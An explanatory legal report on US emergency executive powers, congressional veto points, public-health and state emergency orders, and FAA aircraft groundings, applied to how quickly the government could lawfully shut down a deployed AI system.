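# Emergency Executive Powers and Legislative Veto Points in Shutting Down a Technology Quickly

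## What an emergency power is and where a bill can be blocked

In United States law, an emergency power is authority that a statute gives the executive branch to act at once, without the usual procedure. An official must first make a specified factual finding, for instance that a type of aircraft is unsafe or that a foreign threat endangers the economy. Congress has included such powers in laws on public health, aviation, communications, industrial production and foreign trade. An ordinary bill moves much more slowly because it must win agreement at a series of stages, and one body or group can stop it at each stage. Political scientists call these stages veto points.

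The difference matters most when a technology already in wide use turns out to be dangerous. A shutdown order is a binding order to stop making, offering or using a product or service. The federal government can issue one within days only if an existing statute allows it. Otherwise it has to ask Congress for a new law. Artificial intelligence is an awkward case because Congress wrote most of the emergency statutes for factories, ships, aircraft and radio stations, long before anyone could use an AI model over the internet.

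### Where the authority comes from

A President has no general power to do whatever a crisis seems to require. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a national strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952. A few hours before the deadline, President Harry Truman ordered Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running, because he believed a stoppage would endanger national defense. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, but Congress took no action. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On April 30 a district judge barred Sawyer from continuing the seizure, and the court of appeals suspended that ruling the same day, according to the opinions on FindLaw. The Supreme Court heard argument on May 12 and, according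 to Annenberg Classroom, ruled against Truman by six votes to three on June 2, 55 days after he signed the order.

Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, held that the President's power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Truman did have lawful tools. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which Congress had passed over his veto, let him order the strikers back to work for eighty days, according to Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), a statute on directing private industry for national defense, had a procedure for seizing property, but the government's lawyers called it "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. The Court did not accept that the slowness of a lawful procedure justified bypassing it.

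Judges and lawyers now use the case mostly for a concurring opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts by their relation to Congress:

- **With Congress.** Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication. The President's authority is at its greatest, and anyone who challenges the act carries a heavy burden.
- **Congress silent.** Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the result is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
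- **Against Congress.** The act conflicts with what Congress has said or implied. The President's power is at its lowest, and a court can uphold him only by finding that Congress has no say in the matter.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had already passed three statutes on the subject and Truman had used none of them. Two covered how the government could take property for its own needs, and one covered strikes that threatened the wider economy. Few presidential powers are wholly beyond Congress's reach. Just Security's *Trump's Dictatorial Theory of Presidential Power*, an essay on the executive orders of January 2025, lists as examples the veto, pardons, the removal of high officials whom the President appointed and the recognition of foreign governments. None of these powers would let a President stop a commercial product, so an order to switch off a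 domestic AI service without statutory authority would fall in the twilight zone at best. It might well fall in the last category, since Congress has legislated at length on when the government may commandeer or restrict private business, and Jackson read that kind of legislation as ruling out other methods.

Jackson argued that this did not leave the country helpless, because Congress can grant powers in advance that lie dormant until a war or a declared emergency. In 1939 the Attorney General had counted ninety-nine such grants. Jackson pointed to President Franklin Roosevelt's closing of the nation's banks in March 1933, an industry-wide shutdown for which Roosevelt relied solely on an Act of 1917. Jackson thought this arrangement let people read in the statute how far the power goes and left control of it with someone other than its user. His counterexample was Weimar Germany, whose constitution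 let the President suspend individual rights on his own judgment. Governments invoked the clause more than 250 times in 13 years, and after Hitler persuaded the President to use it, nobody restored the rights.

The argument is weakest in Jackson's confidence that Congress could grant such powers with "ease, expedition and safety." Congress can act quickly when nearly everyone agrees, but it usually doesn't, and much of the political science written since then explains why.

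### Veto points

Ellen Immergut developed the idea of the veto point to explain why doctors were better able to resist health reform in some countries than in others. Swiss, French and Swedish doctors all opposed national health insurance and controls on their fees. Swedish doctors lost the most, although they had the scarcest skills, with 1,120 inhabitants per doctor in 1959 against 710 in Switzerland, and nearly all of them belonged to one association. *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results* (Immergut 1990) traces the difference to the chain of decisions that each proposal had to pass through. A Swedish government with a secure parliamentary majority could count on its decisions standing, but in France the unstable parliament could overturn the government, and in Switzerland opponents could force a referendum. On this account, a lobby's power comes largely from the opportunities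 the political system gives it.

George Tsebelis shifted attention from the places where a bill can be blocked to the actors who can block it. His *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows, as their positions move apart, and as each becomes more united internally. A British-style single-party government has one veto player. The United States has at least three, the House, the Senate and the President, and congressional procedure adds more places where a bill can be blocked.

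| Stage | Who can stop the bill | What gets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Committee, in each chamber | The chair, by never scheduling it, or a majority of members | A committee vote, or a procedure for bypassing the committee |
| House floor | The majority's leaders, who control the schedule, or a majority of those voting | A simple majority |
| Senate debate | 41 senators | 60 votes to end debate |
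| Senate floor | A majority of those voting | A simple majority |
| Agreement between the chambers | Either chamber, by insisting on its own text | The same text in both |
| President | The President, by veto | A signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override |

The Senate could abolish the 60-vote threshold because it comes from the Senate's own rules. The Constitution requires both chambers to pass a bill and present it to the President.

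Counting stages gives only a crude forecast, though. *Veto Points Revisited* (2021), a comparison of health reforms in Slovakia and Hungary, found that an opposition's ability to use veto points depends on how stable the parties' relations are with one another and with their voters. The paper is about new party systems, but the general caution applies here too, because a veto point matters only if somebody there wants to block the bill. The 2024 statute that required TikTok to find a non-Chinese owner or leave the American market passed the House by 352 to 65 and the Senate by 79 to 18, according to Just Security. A shutdown bill that divides the parties, or that threatens an industry with allies on the relevant committee, has a much poorer chance of passing in time than one with that much support.

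### Declaring an emergency, and who can end it

The President can use many of the broadest emergency powers only after declaring a national emergency. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, he publishes the declaration and names the statutes he intends to use. The declaration lets him use only powers that Congress granted in other laws. One of these laws is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets the President block transactions that involve foreign interests. To use it, he must first identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from outside the country and declare an emergency over it, as the Supreme Court explained in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). A declared emergency lapses after a year unless the President renews it, which he can do without Congress's approval. Other emergency powers need no presidential declaration.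 For example, the Federal Aviation Administration can act against an unsafe aircraft based on its own finding.

Congress meant to keep a check on emergency powers, so the 1976 Act originally let the two chambers end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the President. Provisions like this, known as legislative vetoes, were common until a court case about one man's immigration status ended them. Between 1932 and 1975, Congress put 295 legislative vetoes into 196 statutes.

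Jagdish Rai Chadha had overstayed a student visa. In 1974 an immigration judge, acting under authority that Congress had delegated to the Attorney General, suspended his deportation. The immigration statute let either chamber of Congress cancel such a decision, a power known as a legislative veto. On December 12, 1975, a subcommittee chairman introduced a resolution to cancel the suspensions for Chadha and five other people. The House passed it four days later without debate or a recorded vote, before the text had been printed. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court majority held that the House had altered the legal rights of people outside the legislative branch. This was lawmaking, so it required passage by both chambers and presentation to the President. The majority held that the legislative veto was unconstitutional even if it was useful. Presidents had objected to such vetoes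 for decades. A memorandum from Robert Jackson, Franklin Roosevelt's Attorney General, set out Roosevelt's objection to a clause that let Congress end the Lend-Lease program of 1941 by concurrent resolution.

The same reasoning applied to the National Emergencies Act, and in 1985 Congress replaced the act's concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the President can veto. Donald Trump vetoed two such resolutions in 2019. Ending an emergency that the President wants to keep now takes two-thirds of both chambers instead of a majority, so if every member votes, 34 senators or 146 representatives can sustain a veto. The veto points that slow down a new statute also make it harder to end an emergency power once a President has begun to use it.

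### Agencies and courts

To make a general rule, an agency normally has to publish a draft, take public comments and respond to them before the rule binds anyone. This process, called notice-and-comment rulemaking, commonly takes a year or more. The agency can skip it for "good cause", and some emergency statutes let officials issue a binding order directly.

A company that receives a shutdown order can ask a federal judge to suspend it. A temporary restraining order suspends it for days, and a preliminary injunction suspends it while the court decides the case. The company usually has to show that it is likely to win and that it would meanwhile suffer harm that money could not repair.

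A stay is an order by a higher or reviewing court that suspends a ruling or a regulation during review. In the steel case, a stay suspended the injunction within hours, and the government kept control of the mills until the Supreme Court ruled.

Courts may also ask whether Congress meant to delegate so much power. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) and reaffirmed in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), a measure of vast economic or political importance needs clear authorization from Congress, as the law review article *The Major Questions Doctrine* explains. In *Learning Resources*, the Court struck down the tariffs that President Trump had imposed under IEEPA, and Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes. He noted that the Court had rejected a similar argument in *Biden v. Nebraska*,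 the student-loan case. According to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026), he also urged skepticism toward alleged emergencies that intrude on Congress's powers.

Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Three other justices agreed that the tariffs were unlawful but relied on an ordinary reading of the statute. In The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), the law professor Ronald Levin concluded that the doctrine may matter less than it had seemed to, partly because Barrett now treats it as ordinary interpretation under another name. This offers limited comfort to an official who plans to shut down a whole class of AI models under a vaguely worded statute, because the Court ruled against the tariffs six to three and half of that majority did not need the doctrine to do so.

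### What there is to shut down

A deployed AI system is a model already available to users or running inside other products. It has several layers, and an order against one may leave the others working.

The bottom layer is the model weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. An order at this layer could require the developer to stop running the weights, store them securely or delete them. Deletion is hard to verify because a copy kept elsewhere would work as well as the original.

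Most people use hosted models, which run on the provider's or a cloud company's servers and answer requests over the internet. Shutting one down is simple in practice because one company controls access and can withdraw it from everybody, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026 after an export-control letter from the Commerce Department.

A hosted service often runs on machines rented from a cloud company. An order to the cloud company could cut off a developer who refuses to cooperate, as well as customers who run a model of their own on rented hardware. Such an order is less precise, because the cloud company may not know which model a customer is running, and cutting off the customer stops everything else they run on those machines.

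Products such as coding assistants, customer-service tools and medical software are built on the service. They send requests to the model and use its replies, so if the model stops running, they fail or switch to a competitor's. A regulator could stop one dangerous product and leave the model running. If officials considered shutting down the model instead, they would have to weigh the harm quickly, because people may rely on some of the affected products for their safety.

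Downloaded copies are the hardest to shut down. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. The government can order the publisher and the websites that distribute the model to stop, and perhaps forbid its use, but it cannot remotely turn off copies on private machines, many of which are in other countries. For these models, a shutdown order mostly limits further spread.

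Whether a given power would work against such a system depends on who may act, on what finding, against what target, how fast the order binds, and who can undo it. A power might bind within hours but cover only exports, for example, or only physical goods. Besides courts and Congress, a President can in effect undo a measure by declining to enforce it. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok statute two days before it took effect in January 2025. The day after it took effect, a new President took office, and he soon told the Attorney General not to enforce it for 75 days.

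## Public-health orders and state emergency declarations

Public-health law gives officials some of their broadest emergency powers, and lawsuits over COVID-19 measures showed the limits of many of those powers. The main federal power comes from section 361 of the Public Health Service Act of 1944. In 2020 and 2021, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used it to keep cruise ships in port, stop landlords from evicting tenants and make travelers wear masks. The states relied on their own statutes and ordered far more closures.

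### What section 361 allows

Section 264 of title 42 of the U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*, authorizes the Surgeon General, with the approval of the Secretary of Health and Human Services, to make and enforce the regulations he judges necessary to keep communicable diseases from entering the country or spreading from one state to another. A 1966 reorganization moved the Surgeon General's functions to the Secretary, and a regulation now delegates this power to the Director of the CDC.

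A second sentence lists what he may provide for in carrying out those regulations: inspection, fumigation, disinfection, sanitation, pest extermination, the destruction of infected or contaminated animals and articles, and "other measures" that he judges necessary. The rules on detaining people are stricter. Officials may detain people only for diseases that the President has named in an executive order, such as cholera, plague and pandemic influenza. Inside the country, they may examine only a person they reasonably believe to be infected, and may detain that person only if the examination confirms the infection.

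The CDC Director can act without a presidential emergency declaration. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Measures in the event of inadequate local control* (2000), the Director must find that a state's health authorities have not done enough to stop a disease from spreading to other states. The Director can then act immediately if he also finds good cause to skip public comment. Violators of the CDC's eviction moratorium faced a fine of up to $250,000 and a year in jail.

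Almost every lawsuit over section 361 has depended on whether the list of measures in its second sentence limits the power granted in its first. If it does, the CDC may take only measures that resemble fumigation or inspection. Otherwise, the agency may do whatever it judges necessary against a disease, including closing an industry.

### Three CDC orders in court

The cruise-ship orders came closest to shutting down an industry. On March 13, 2020, members of a trade group that represented 95 percent of the industry voluntarily stopped sailing, and the next day the CDC issued a no-sail order for the remaining ships. The CDC extended the order three times, then replaced it at the end of October with a four-phase conditional order. This required each operator to build a laboratory for testing crew, run simulated voyages, apply for a certificate and limit voyages to seven days. By June 4, 2021,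 two of about 59 eligible ships had certificates.

Florida had sued in April, and it could do so because the shutdown had cost the state money, including about $20 million in unemployment benefits for former cruise workers, compared with less than $500,000 in a normal year. In *State of Florida v. Becerra* (2021), Judge Steven Merryday of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida reviewed the history of federal quarantine and found inspections, disinfection and short detentions, but nothing like a fifteen-month halt to a multi-billion-dollar industry. The government's lawyers argued that the only limit on the CDC Director's power was the Director's own judgment of what was necessary. Merryday answered that the statute's list of measures would then serve no purpose, and that Congress had authorized only measures of the same kind as those it named.

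Merryday's preliminary injunction covered only ships using Florida ports, and he delayed it until July 18 (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2021). The day before the injunction was to take effect, the federal appeals court in Atlanta suspended it by a vote of two to one. Within a week the same judges withdrew their order and let the injunction stand (Shepardson, *U.S. Court Reverses Course (Again) On Florida's Suspension of CDC Cruise Restrictions*, 2021). The CDC let the conditional order expire in January 2022 and dropped its appeal three days later (WUSF, *CDC drops its appeal in case on Florida's cruise industry restrictions*, 2022). The appeals court never decided whether Merryday had read section 361 correctly.

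The Supreme Court did consider the statute in the eviction case. Congress had imposed a 120-day moratorium in March 2020 for federally supported housing and let it lapse in July. In September the CDC imposed its own, which covered all rental housing in the country. Congress extended that order by one month, and the CDC then extended it to the end of July 2021. A district judge ruled against it in May but stayed her ruling during the appeal. In June the Supreme Court left the stay in place by one vote. Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought the moratorium was unlawful but voted to keep the stay because the moratorium had only a few weeks left to run. Three days after it expired, the CDC reimposed it in counties with high transmission.

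On August 26, 2021, in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*, the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to lift the stay that had kept the CDC's eviction moratorium in force, which ended the moratorium. The majority read the list of measures in section 361 of the Public Health Service Act as a guide to what Congress had in mind, namely measures that identify, isolate or destroy the disease itself. It reasoned that evictions affect contagion only indirectly, since some evicted tenants might move to another state and some of those might be infected. It added that the CDC needed clear authority from Congress because the moratorium covered at least 80 percent of the country, including between 6 and 17 million tenants at risk of eviction. It called section 361 "a wafer-thin reed on which to rest such sweeping power."

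Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, read the second sentence as adding to the first. A drafter of the 1944 act had told Congress that the second sentence was there to expressly authorize inspections and other enforcement steps. Breyer also pointed out that health officials had restricted evictions during the influenza outbreak of 1920, and that the statute undoubtedly permits quarantine, which arguably restricts people more than a ban on evictions does. The quarantine argument is a good one but doesn't fully answer the majority, because quarantine restricts people who carry the disease, while the moratorium restricted landlords. The majority's interpretation now governs, whichever reading is better.

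The mask order of February 2021 looked easier to defend, since masks do act on the virus. It covered planes, trains, buses, ride-shares and the stations that serve them. In *Health Freedom Defense Fund v. Biden* (2022), Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida acknowledged that at first sight the order was closer to the statute than the cruise or eviction orders. The government called it a form of "sanitation". In dictionaries of the 1940s, that word could mean either cleaning something or keeping it clean, and she chose the first meaning because the surrounding words in the statute describe active cleaning. "Wearing a mask cleans nothing," she wrote. She also held that the CDC should have taken public comments first. She vacated the order nationwide, more than fourteen months after it began.

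That ruling no longer stands either. The public-health emergency ended on May 11, 2023, and the mask order would have expired with it. In *Health Freedom Defense Fund v. President of the United States* (2023), Judge Charles Wilson wrote for the appeals court that the case was moot because no live dispute remained. The court vacated Mizelle's decision and ordered her to dismiss the case. *The CDC Transportation Mask Mandate and Mootness* (Network for Public Health Law, 2023) explains this outcome for health officials. An agency can thus use a doubtful emergency power for a year or more without the courts ever finally deciding whether it had that power.

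### The workplace vaccination rule

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has an emergency power better suited to a sudden technological hazard. It can issue an emergency standard that binds employers as soon as it is published, if it finds that workers face "grave danger" from a harmful agent or a new hazard and that the standard is necessary to protect them. OSHA had issued only nine of these standards before the pandemic. Challengers took six to court, and only one of the six survived in full.

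In November 2021 OSHA ordered employers with 100 or more workers to require vaccination or weekly testing, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *National Federation of Independent Business v. Department of Labor*. The rule covered about 84 million people. Scores of states, companies and trade groups sued in every regional court of appeals, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Supreme Court Report*. The appeals court in New Orleans promptly stayed the rule. The appeals court in Cincinnati, chosen by random draw to hear all the cases, lifted the stay by two votes to one. On January 13, 2022, the Supreme Court stayed the rule again, by six votes to three.

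The majority reasoned that Congress had told OSHA to regulate workplace dangers, while people also catch COVID-19 at home, at school and at sporting events. It accepted that OSHA could regulate jobs with a special risk, such as research on the virus or work in cramped quarters. On the same day, in *Biden v. Missouri*, the Court voted five to four to allow a vaccination requirement for staff at hospitals and other facilities that take Medicare or Medicaid money. Congress had expressly let the health secretary set conditions on those facilities to protect their patients. This rule was narrower than OSHA's and closer to its agency's usual work.

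OSHA could use the same power against an AI system that endangers workers, such as one that controls warehouse machinery. Its order would bind employers and protect employees, so it could not take a chatbot away from the public.

### Governors and the police power

States can go further than the federal government because they hold the police power, a general authority to protect health, safety and welfare, while Congress has only the powers the Constitution lists. The leading case is *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). During a smallpox outbreak in 1902, the board of health in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered residents to be vaccinated, as state law expressly allowed local boards to do. Henning Jacobson refused and was fined five dollars. The Supreme Court upheld the fine by seven votes to two, and said that judges should step in only if a health measure has no real or substantial relation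 to its purpose or plainly invades a constitutional right.

A governor still needs statutory authority, much as the President does, and every state has an emergency statute. According to an essay by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, legislatures wrote many of these laws with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, and often defined a disaster to include any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. Many of the laws let a governor who declares an emergency suspend regulatory statutes, restrict movement and commandeer private property.

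California's Emergency Services Act matters most for AI because OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco. The act covers conditions of extreme peril to people or property, such as cyberterrorism, fire and epidemic. During a state of emergency, the governor may exercise all of the state's police power in the affected area. He may also commandeer private property, except newspapers and broadcasting stations, if the state pays its reasonable value.

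Early in the pandemic, courts mostly let governors close businesses. On March 19, 2020, Governor Tom Wolf of Pennsylvania ordered all businesses he did not class as "life-sustaining" to close their premises. Several businesses and a candidate's campaign committee sued, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the order on April 13 in *Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf*. It held that a pandemic counted as a disaster under Pennsylvania's emergency code, and that the state did not owe compensation for a temporary closure meant to protect lives. Courts did not approve any federal agency action that broad.

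Other state courts were stricter, usually because an official had proceeded without the legislature. In April 2020, Wisconsin's acting health secretary, Andrea Palm, issued a stay-at-home order that also closed nonessential businesses. The legislature sued, and on May 13 the Wisconsin Supreme Court struck down nearly all of the order, 4–3. The majority in *Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm* held that an order addressed to everyone in the state was a general rule, so Palm should have used the state's rulemaking procedure, which gives legislators a chance to block a rule. She had not used the state's faster procedure for emergency rules either. A statute allowing her department to take all necessary emergency measures against disease did not make the order valid.

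A 1976 Michigan law required legislative approval for any emergency lasting more than 28 days. The legislature extended the COVID-19 emergency only to April 30, 2020, but Governor Gretchen Whitmer kept issuing orders, partly under a 1945 law with no time limit. In October, all seven justices of the Michigan Supreme Court agreed that the 1976 law gave her no authority after April 30. Four of them also struck down the 1945 law because it gave the governor lawmaking power for an indefinite period and required only that her orders be reasonable and necessary.

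*Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo* (2020) concerned religious freedom, not delegation. New York Governor Andrew Cuomo had limited worship to 10 people in the zones with the most infections and to 25 in the next tier, while businesses he classed as essential, such as acupuncture clinics and campgrounds, could admit any number. The U.S. Supreme Court blocked the limits by five votes to four, applying its most demanding test because the rules treated religion worse than comparable activities. By then Cuomo had moved the churches and synagogues that sued into a less restricted zone, but the majority noted that he could move them back at any time.

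These rulings suggest that the size of a shutdown matters less in state courts than in federal ones. Courts upheld Pennsylvania's order, which closed much of the state's economy, but blocked New York's limits, which applied to a few neighborhoods. Orders were most likely to be upheld early in a crisis, when a statute plainly covered the event and the governor treated similar activities alike. Courts became less willing to uphold them as the months passed and legislatures objected.

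Legislatures and voters then limited how long emergencies could last. In June 2020 Pennsylvania's legislature tried to end the COVID-19 emergency by a resolution that it did not send to the governor. The state's Supreme Court held, on reasoning close to the U.S. Supreme Court's in *Chadha*, that the resolution had to go to Governor Wolf, who could veto it. In May 2021 voters amended the state constitution so that an emergency ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and the legislature can end one sooner without the governor's agreement. Kentucky limited many emergency orders to 30 days unless its legislature extends them, and Ohio's legislature gave itself power to cancel an emergency after 30 days. Congress could not regain the power to end a national emergency by a resolution that the President cannot veto without amending the federal Constitution.

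### Whether these powers reach an AI system

Section 361 gives the CDC little power to shut down a technology. Software cannot carry a communicable disease. The harder case is a chatbot that helps somebody make one. If the CDC ordered the provider to shut it down, the order's purpose would fit the first sentence of the statute, but the measure would not resemble any of those listed in the second. Before anyone was infected, a person would have to act on the chatbot's answer, the experiment would have to succeed, and the pathogen would have to be released. The Supreme Court found the shorter chain from eviction to infection too long. The CDC could act on what the disease had physically touched, for instance by destroying contaminated laboratory equipment or quarantining exposed staff, but this would not stop the model from running.

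A governor's emergency statute is a much better candidate. In the Cato Institute's account of a 2026 conference, an employee of a leading AI laboratory speculated that swarms of AI agents could take hospital systems offline. Such an attack, while under way, would probably count as a man-made disaster in many states, and as cyberterrorism in California if people had directed it. The governor could declare an emergency the same day and order the developer to stop the model. The developer's managers and engineers work in the state, so the order would bind the people who control the model even if its servers were elsewhere. The Constitution does not always require a hearing first. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court allowed inspectors to halt dangerous mining at once, with a hearing afterwards.

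A warning that a model might cause a disaster may not justify a declaration, because most emergency statutes require a disaster that is happening or imminent, and a company's own test results may not show that. The Cato essay warns about this use of emergency powers and calls for legislatures to require objective findings and early votes. The *Michigan* ruling would also give a developer a good argument against any statute that lets the governor do anything "necessary" for as long as he likes. That argument failed in California in 2021, when an appeals court upheld the Emergency Services Act's broad grant of power, partly because the act requires the governor to end an emergency as soon as conditions allow. A statute written for AI, such as California's proposed shutdown power, would leave less room for dispute over whether the legislature meant to cover AI.

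Developers would also raise federal objections. One is that a state may not burden interstate commerce too heavily, and stopping a hosted model would cut off customers in every state. The Supreme Court weakened this objection in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it refused to strike down a California pork law merely because most of its effects fell on farmers elsewhere. The Court has not decided whether a model's output is protected speech. If it is, an order that singled out AI chat services while leaving similar software alone could face the kind of scrutiny that defeated Cuomo's limits on worship. A claim for compensation looks weaker, because in *Miller v. Schoene* (1928) the Court let Virginia order the felling of diseased cedar trees to save nearby apple orchards without paying for the trees themselves. If the state commandeered a data center for its own use, however,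 it would normally have to pay.

A governor could more easily enforce an order against a data center in the state than one against an out-of-state developer, because officials could go to the building. But the order would accomplish less, because the provider of a hosted model can usually move its traffic within hours to servers in another state, where the governor has no authority.

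## Emergency airworthiness directives and aircraft groundings

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground a type of aircraft nationwide within a day of deciding to, whereas a governor's order applies only within one state. Airlines and manufacturers seldom challenge a grounding in court. The FAA usually acts through an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order that addresses an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft or part. It can also issue a broader emergency order, which it used to ground the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.

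### The steps of a directive

The grounding of the MD-11, a three-engine cargo jet, went through every step of this process. On November 4, 2025, the left engine and the pylon that attached it to the wing tore off a UPS MD-11 during takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed the three pilots and 12 people on the ground, according to WTOP News' *The MD-11 cargo planes like the one in last fall’s deadly UPS* (2026).

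The FAA usually learns of a defect from an accident, an inspection or a manufacturer's report, and an early warning doesn't always lead to action. In 2011 Boeing, which had bought the MD-11's manufacturer, documented four failures of a part that helps hold the engines on, but concluded that they did not endanger flight.

Under part 39 of its regulations (eCFR, *Airworthiness Directives*), the FAA can issue a directive only if it finds that a product has an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. The FAA does not have to know the cause. It grounded the MD-11 while investigators were still working out why the engine had come off, according to FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2025-23-51* (2025). Under the procedure in a draft revision of FAA's *Airworthiness Directives Manual*, an engineer and several managers sign a worksheet on the defect,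 and an agency lawyer reviews the directive. Everyone who must agree normally works for the FAA, so the directive faces no outside veto point before it takes effect.

Notice-and-comment rulemaking would ordinarily come next. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on agency rulemaking, has a good-cause exception that applies only if that procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Under the manual, staff should use the exception reluctantly. They may use it when waiting for comments would endanger people, but not to make up for the agency's own delay. They must also justify each requirement separately. For example, an urgent defect can support an immediate inspection, while a modification due years later normally has to go out for comment.

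In *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), the FAA found the MD-11 defect too severe to wait for notice and comment. The CDC had claimed the same exception for its mask order, but Judge Mizelle rejected the claim. The FAA's claim is easier to defend because it concerns a specific defect in a specific product, which could bring down the next flight.

The FAA sends an emergency directive directly to all known owners and operators. Airlines receive it by email and must confirm receipt, under the notification procedure in FAA's *N 8900.386*. At this stage the directive binds only those who receive it, according to FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directives*. It takes effect for them immediately, and each flight that does not comply is a separate violation.

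Publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, extends the directive to everyone else, normally within 30 days. The published text must match the emergency version so that all operators face the same rules for the same defect. The FAA sent out the MD-11 directive on November 8 and published it on November 14. That day it also sent operators a wider version that added the DC-10 and MD-10, which have similar engine mounts. The wider directive took effect for everyone on December 1, and the agency accepted comments until January 8, two months after it grounded the MD-11.

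The directive barred each aircraft from flying until its operator had inspected it and made any repairs using a method approved by a designated FAA manager. In practice this grounded the type, since Boeing still had to develop a fix. McGarvey (2026), a Kentucky congressman, urged the FAA on April 24 to ground the MD-11 permanently. In May the agency instead approved Boeing's procedure, which replaces a bearing in the engine mount and adds inspections. FedEx resumed MD-11 flights on May 10 and had expected the grounding to cost up to $175 million, according to AVweb's *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Operations*.

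### Directives and emergency orders

The FAA's other power is in section 46105(c) of title 49 (*Regulations and orders*). If the Administrator believes an emergency related to safety in air commerce requires immediate action, he may issue orders "with or without notice" and without following the Administrative Procedure Act's rulemaking steps. He must then immediately begin a proceeding about the emergency. Congress's audit office, GAO (1998), found that nearly 60 percent of emergency orders from fiscal years 1990 to 1997 suspended or revoked an individual pilot's operating or medical certificate.

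The much larger order against the 737 MAX, FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), barred U.S. airlines from flying the aircraft anywhere and everyone else from flying it in the United States. Aircraft already in the air could land but not take off again. An airline that disobeyed risked losing its operating certificate, which would have ended its business, and a pilot risked a fine or the loss of a license.

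A directive would have bound only operators of American-registered aircraft, while the order also covered foreign airlines. The FAA also had to establish less than a directive would have required. It found that new evidence from the wreckage and satellite tracking showed similarities between two crashes, and that a shared cause was possible enough to warrant investigation, but it did not identify an unsafe condition in the design.

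The two instruments can also be used in sequence, with an emergency order stopping a product while officials find out what is wrong and a directive then setting the terms for its return. When the FAA lifted the 737 MAX grounding order in November 2020, it issued a directive requiring corrective action before each American-registered aircraft flew again (FAA, *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order*, 2020).

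### From accident to order

In the cases below, the FAA acted between one day and about four weeks after the triggering event. For the 737 MAX, the triggering event is the second crash.

| Aircraft | Event | FAA action | Aircraft affected | Length of grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10 | Engine tore off, May 25, 1979 | June 6, 12 days later | 138 in the US | 37 days |
| Boeing 787 | Battery fire, January 7, 2013, and a second battery failure on January 16 | January 16, 9 days after the first | 6 in the US, 50 worldwide | About 3 months |
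| Boeing 737 MAX | Second fatal crash, March 10, 2019 | March 13, 3 days later | 371 worldwide | 20 months |
| Boeing 737-9 | Door plug blew out, January 5, 2024 | January 6, 1 day later | About 171 worldwide | 18 days |
| MD-11 | Engine tore off, November 4, 2025 | November 8, 4 days later | 167 in the US, with related models | 6 months |
| Airbus A320 family | Uncommanded descent, October 30, 2025 | November 28, 29 days later | About 545 in the US, 6,000 worldwide | No grounding of the type |

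The DC-10 is the only case in the table where a court pressed the FAA to ground an aircraft. An American Airlines DC-10 lost its left engine on takeoff from Chicago and crashed, killing 273 people. The FAA first ordered inspections and let aircraft that passed return to service. The Airline Passengers Association sued, and on June 5 a federal judge in Washington ordered the agency to ground the fleet. The next day, after inspectors reported more cracks, the FAA suspended the DC-10's type certificate, its approval of the aircraft's design.

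The FAA also banned foreign DC-10s from American airspace, even after several European governments had cleared their airlines' DC-10s to fly. Foreign airlines challenged the ban, and in *British Caledonian Airways v. Bond* (1981) the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the FAA had violated its duty under an international treaty to recognize other countries' airworthiness certificates. The ruling came long after the ban had ended and did not address the FAA's power to ground American airlines.

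The 737 MAX case shows that the legal power to act quickly does not guarantee a quick decision. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people. Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive on faulty sensor readings that could cause the aircraft to pitch down. The directive gave American operators three days to add instructions for pilots to their flight manuals but did not ground the aircraft, according to FlightGlobal's *FAA issues emergency 737 Max airworthiness order*. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people.

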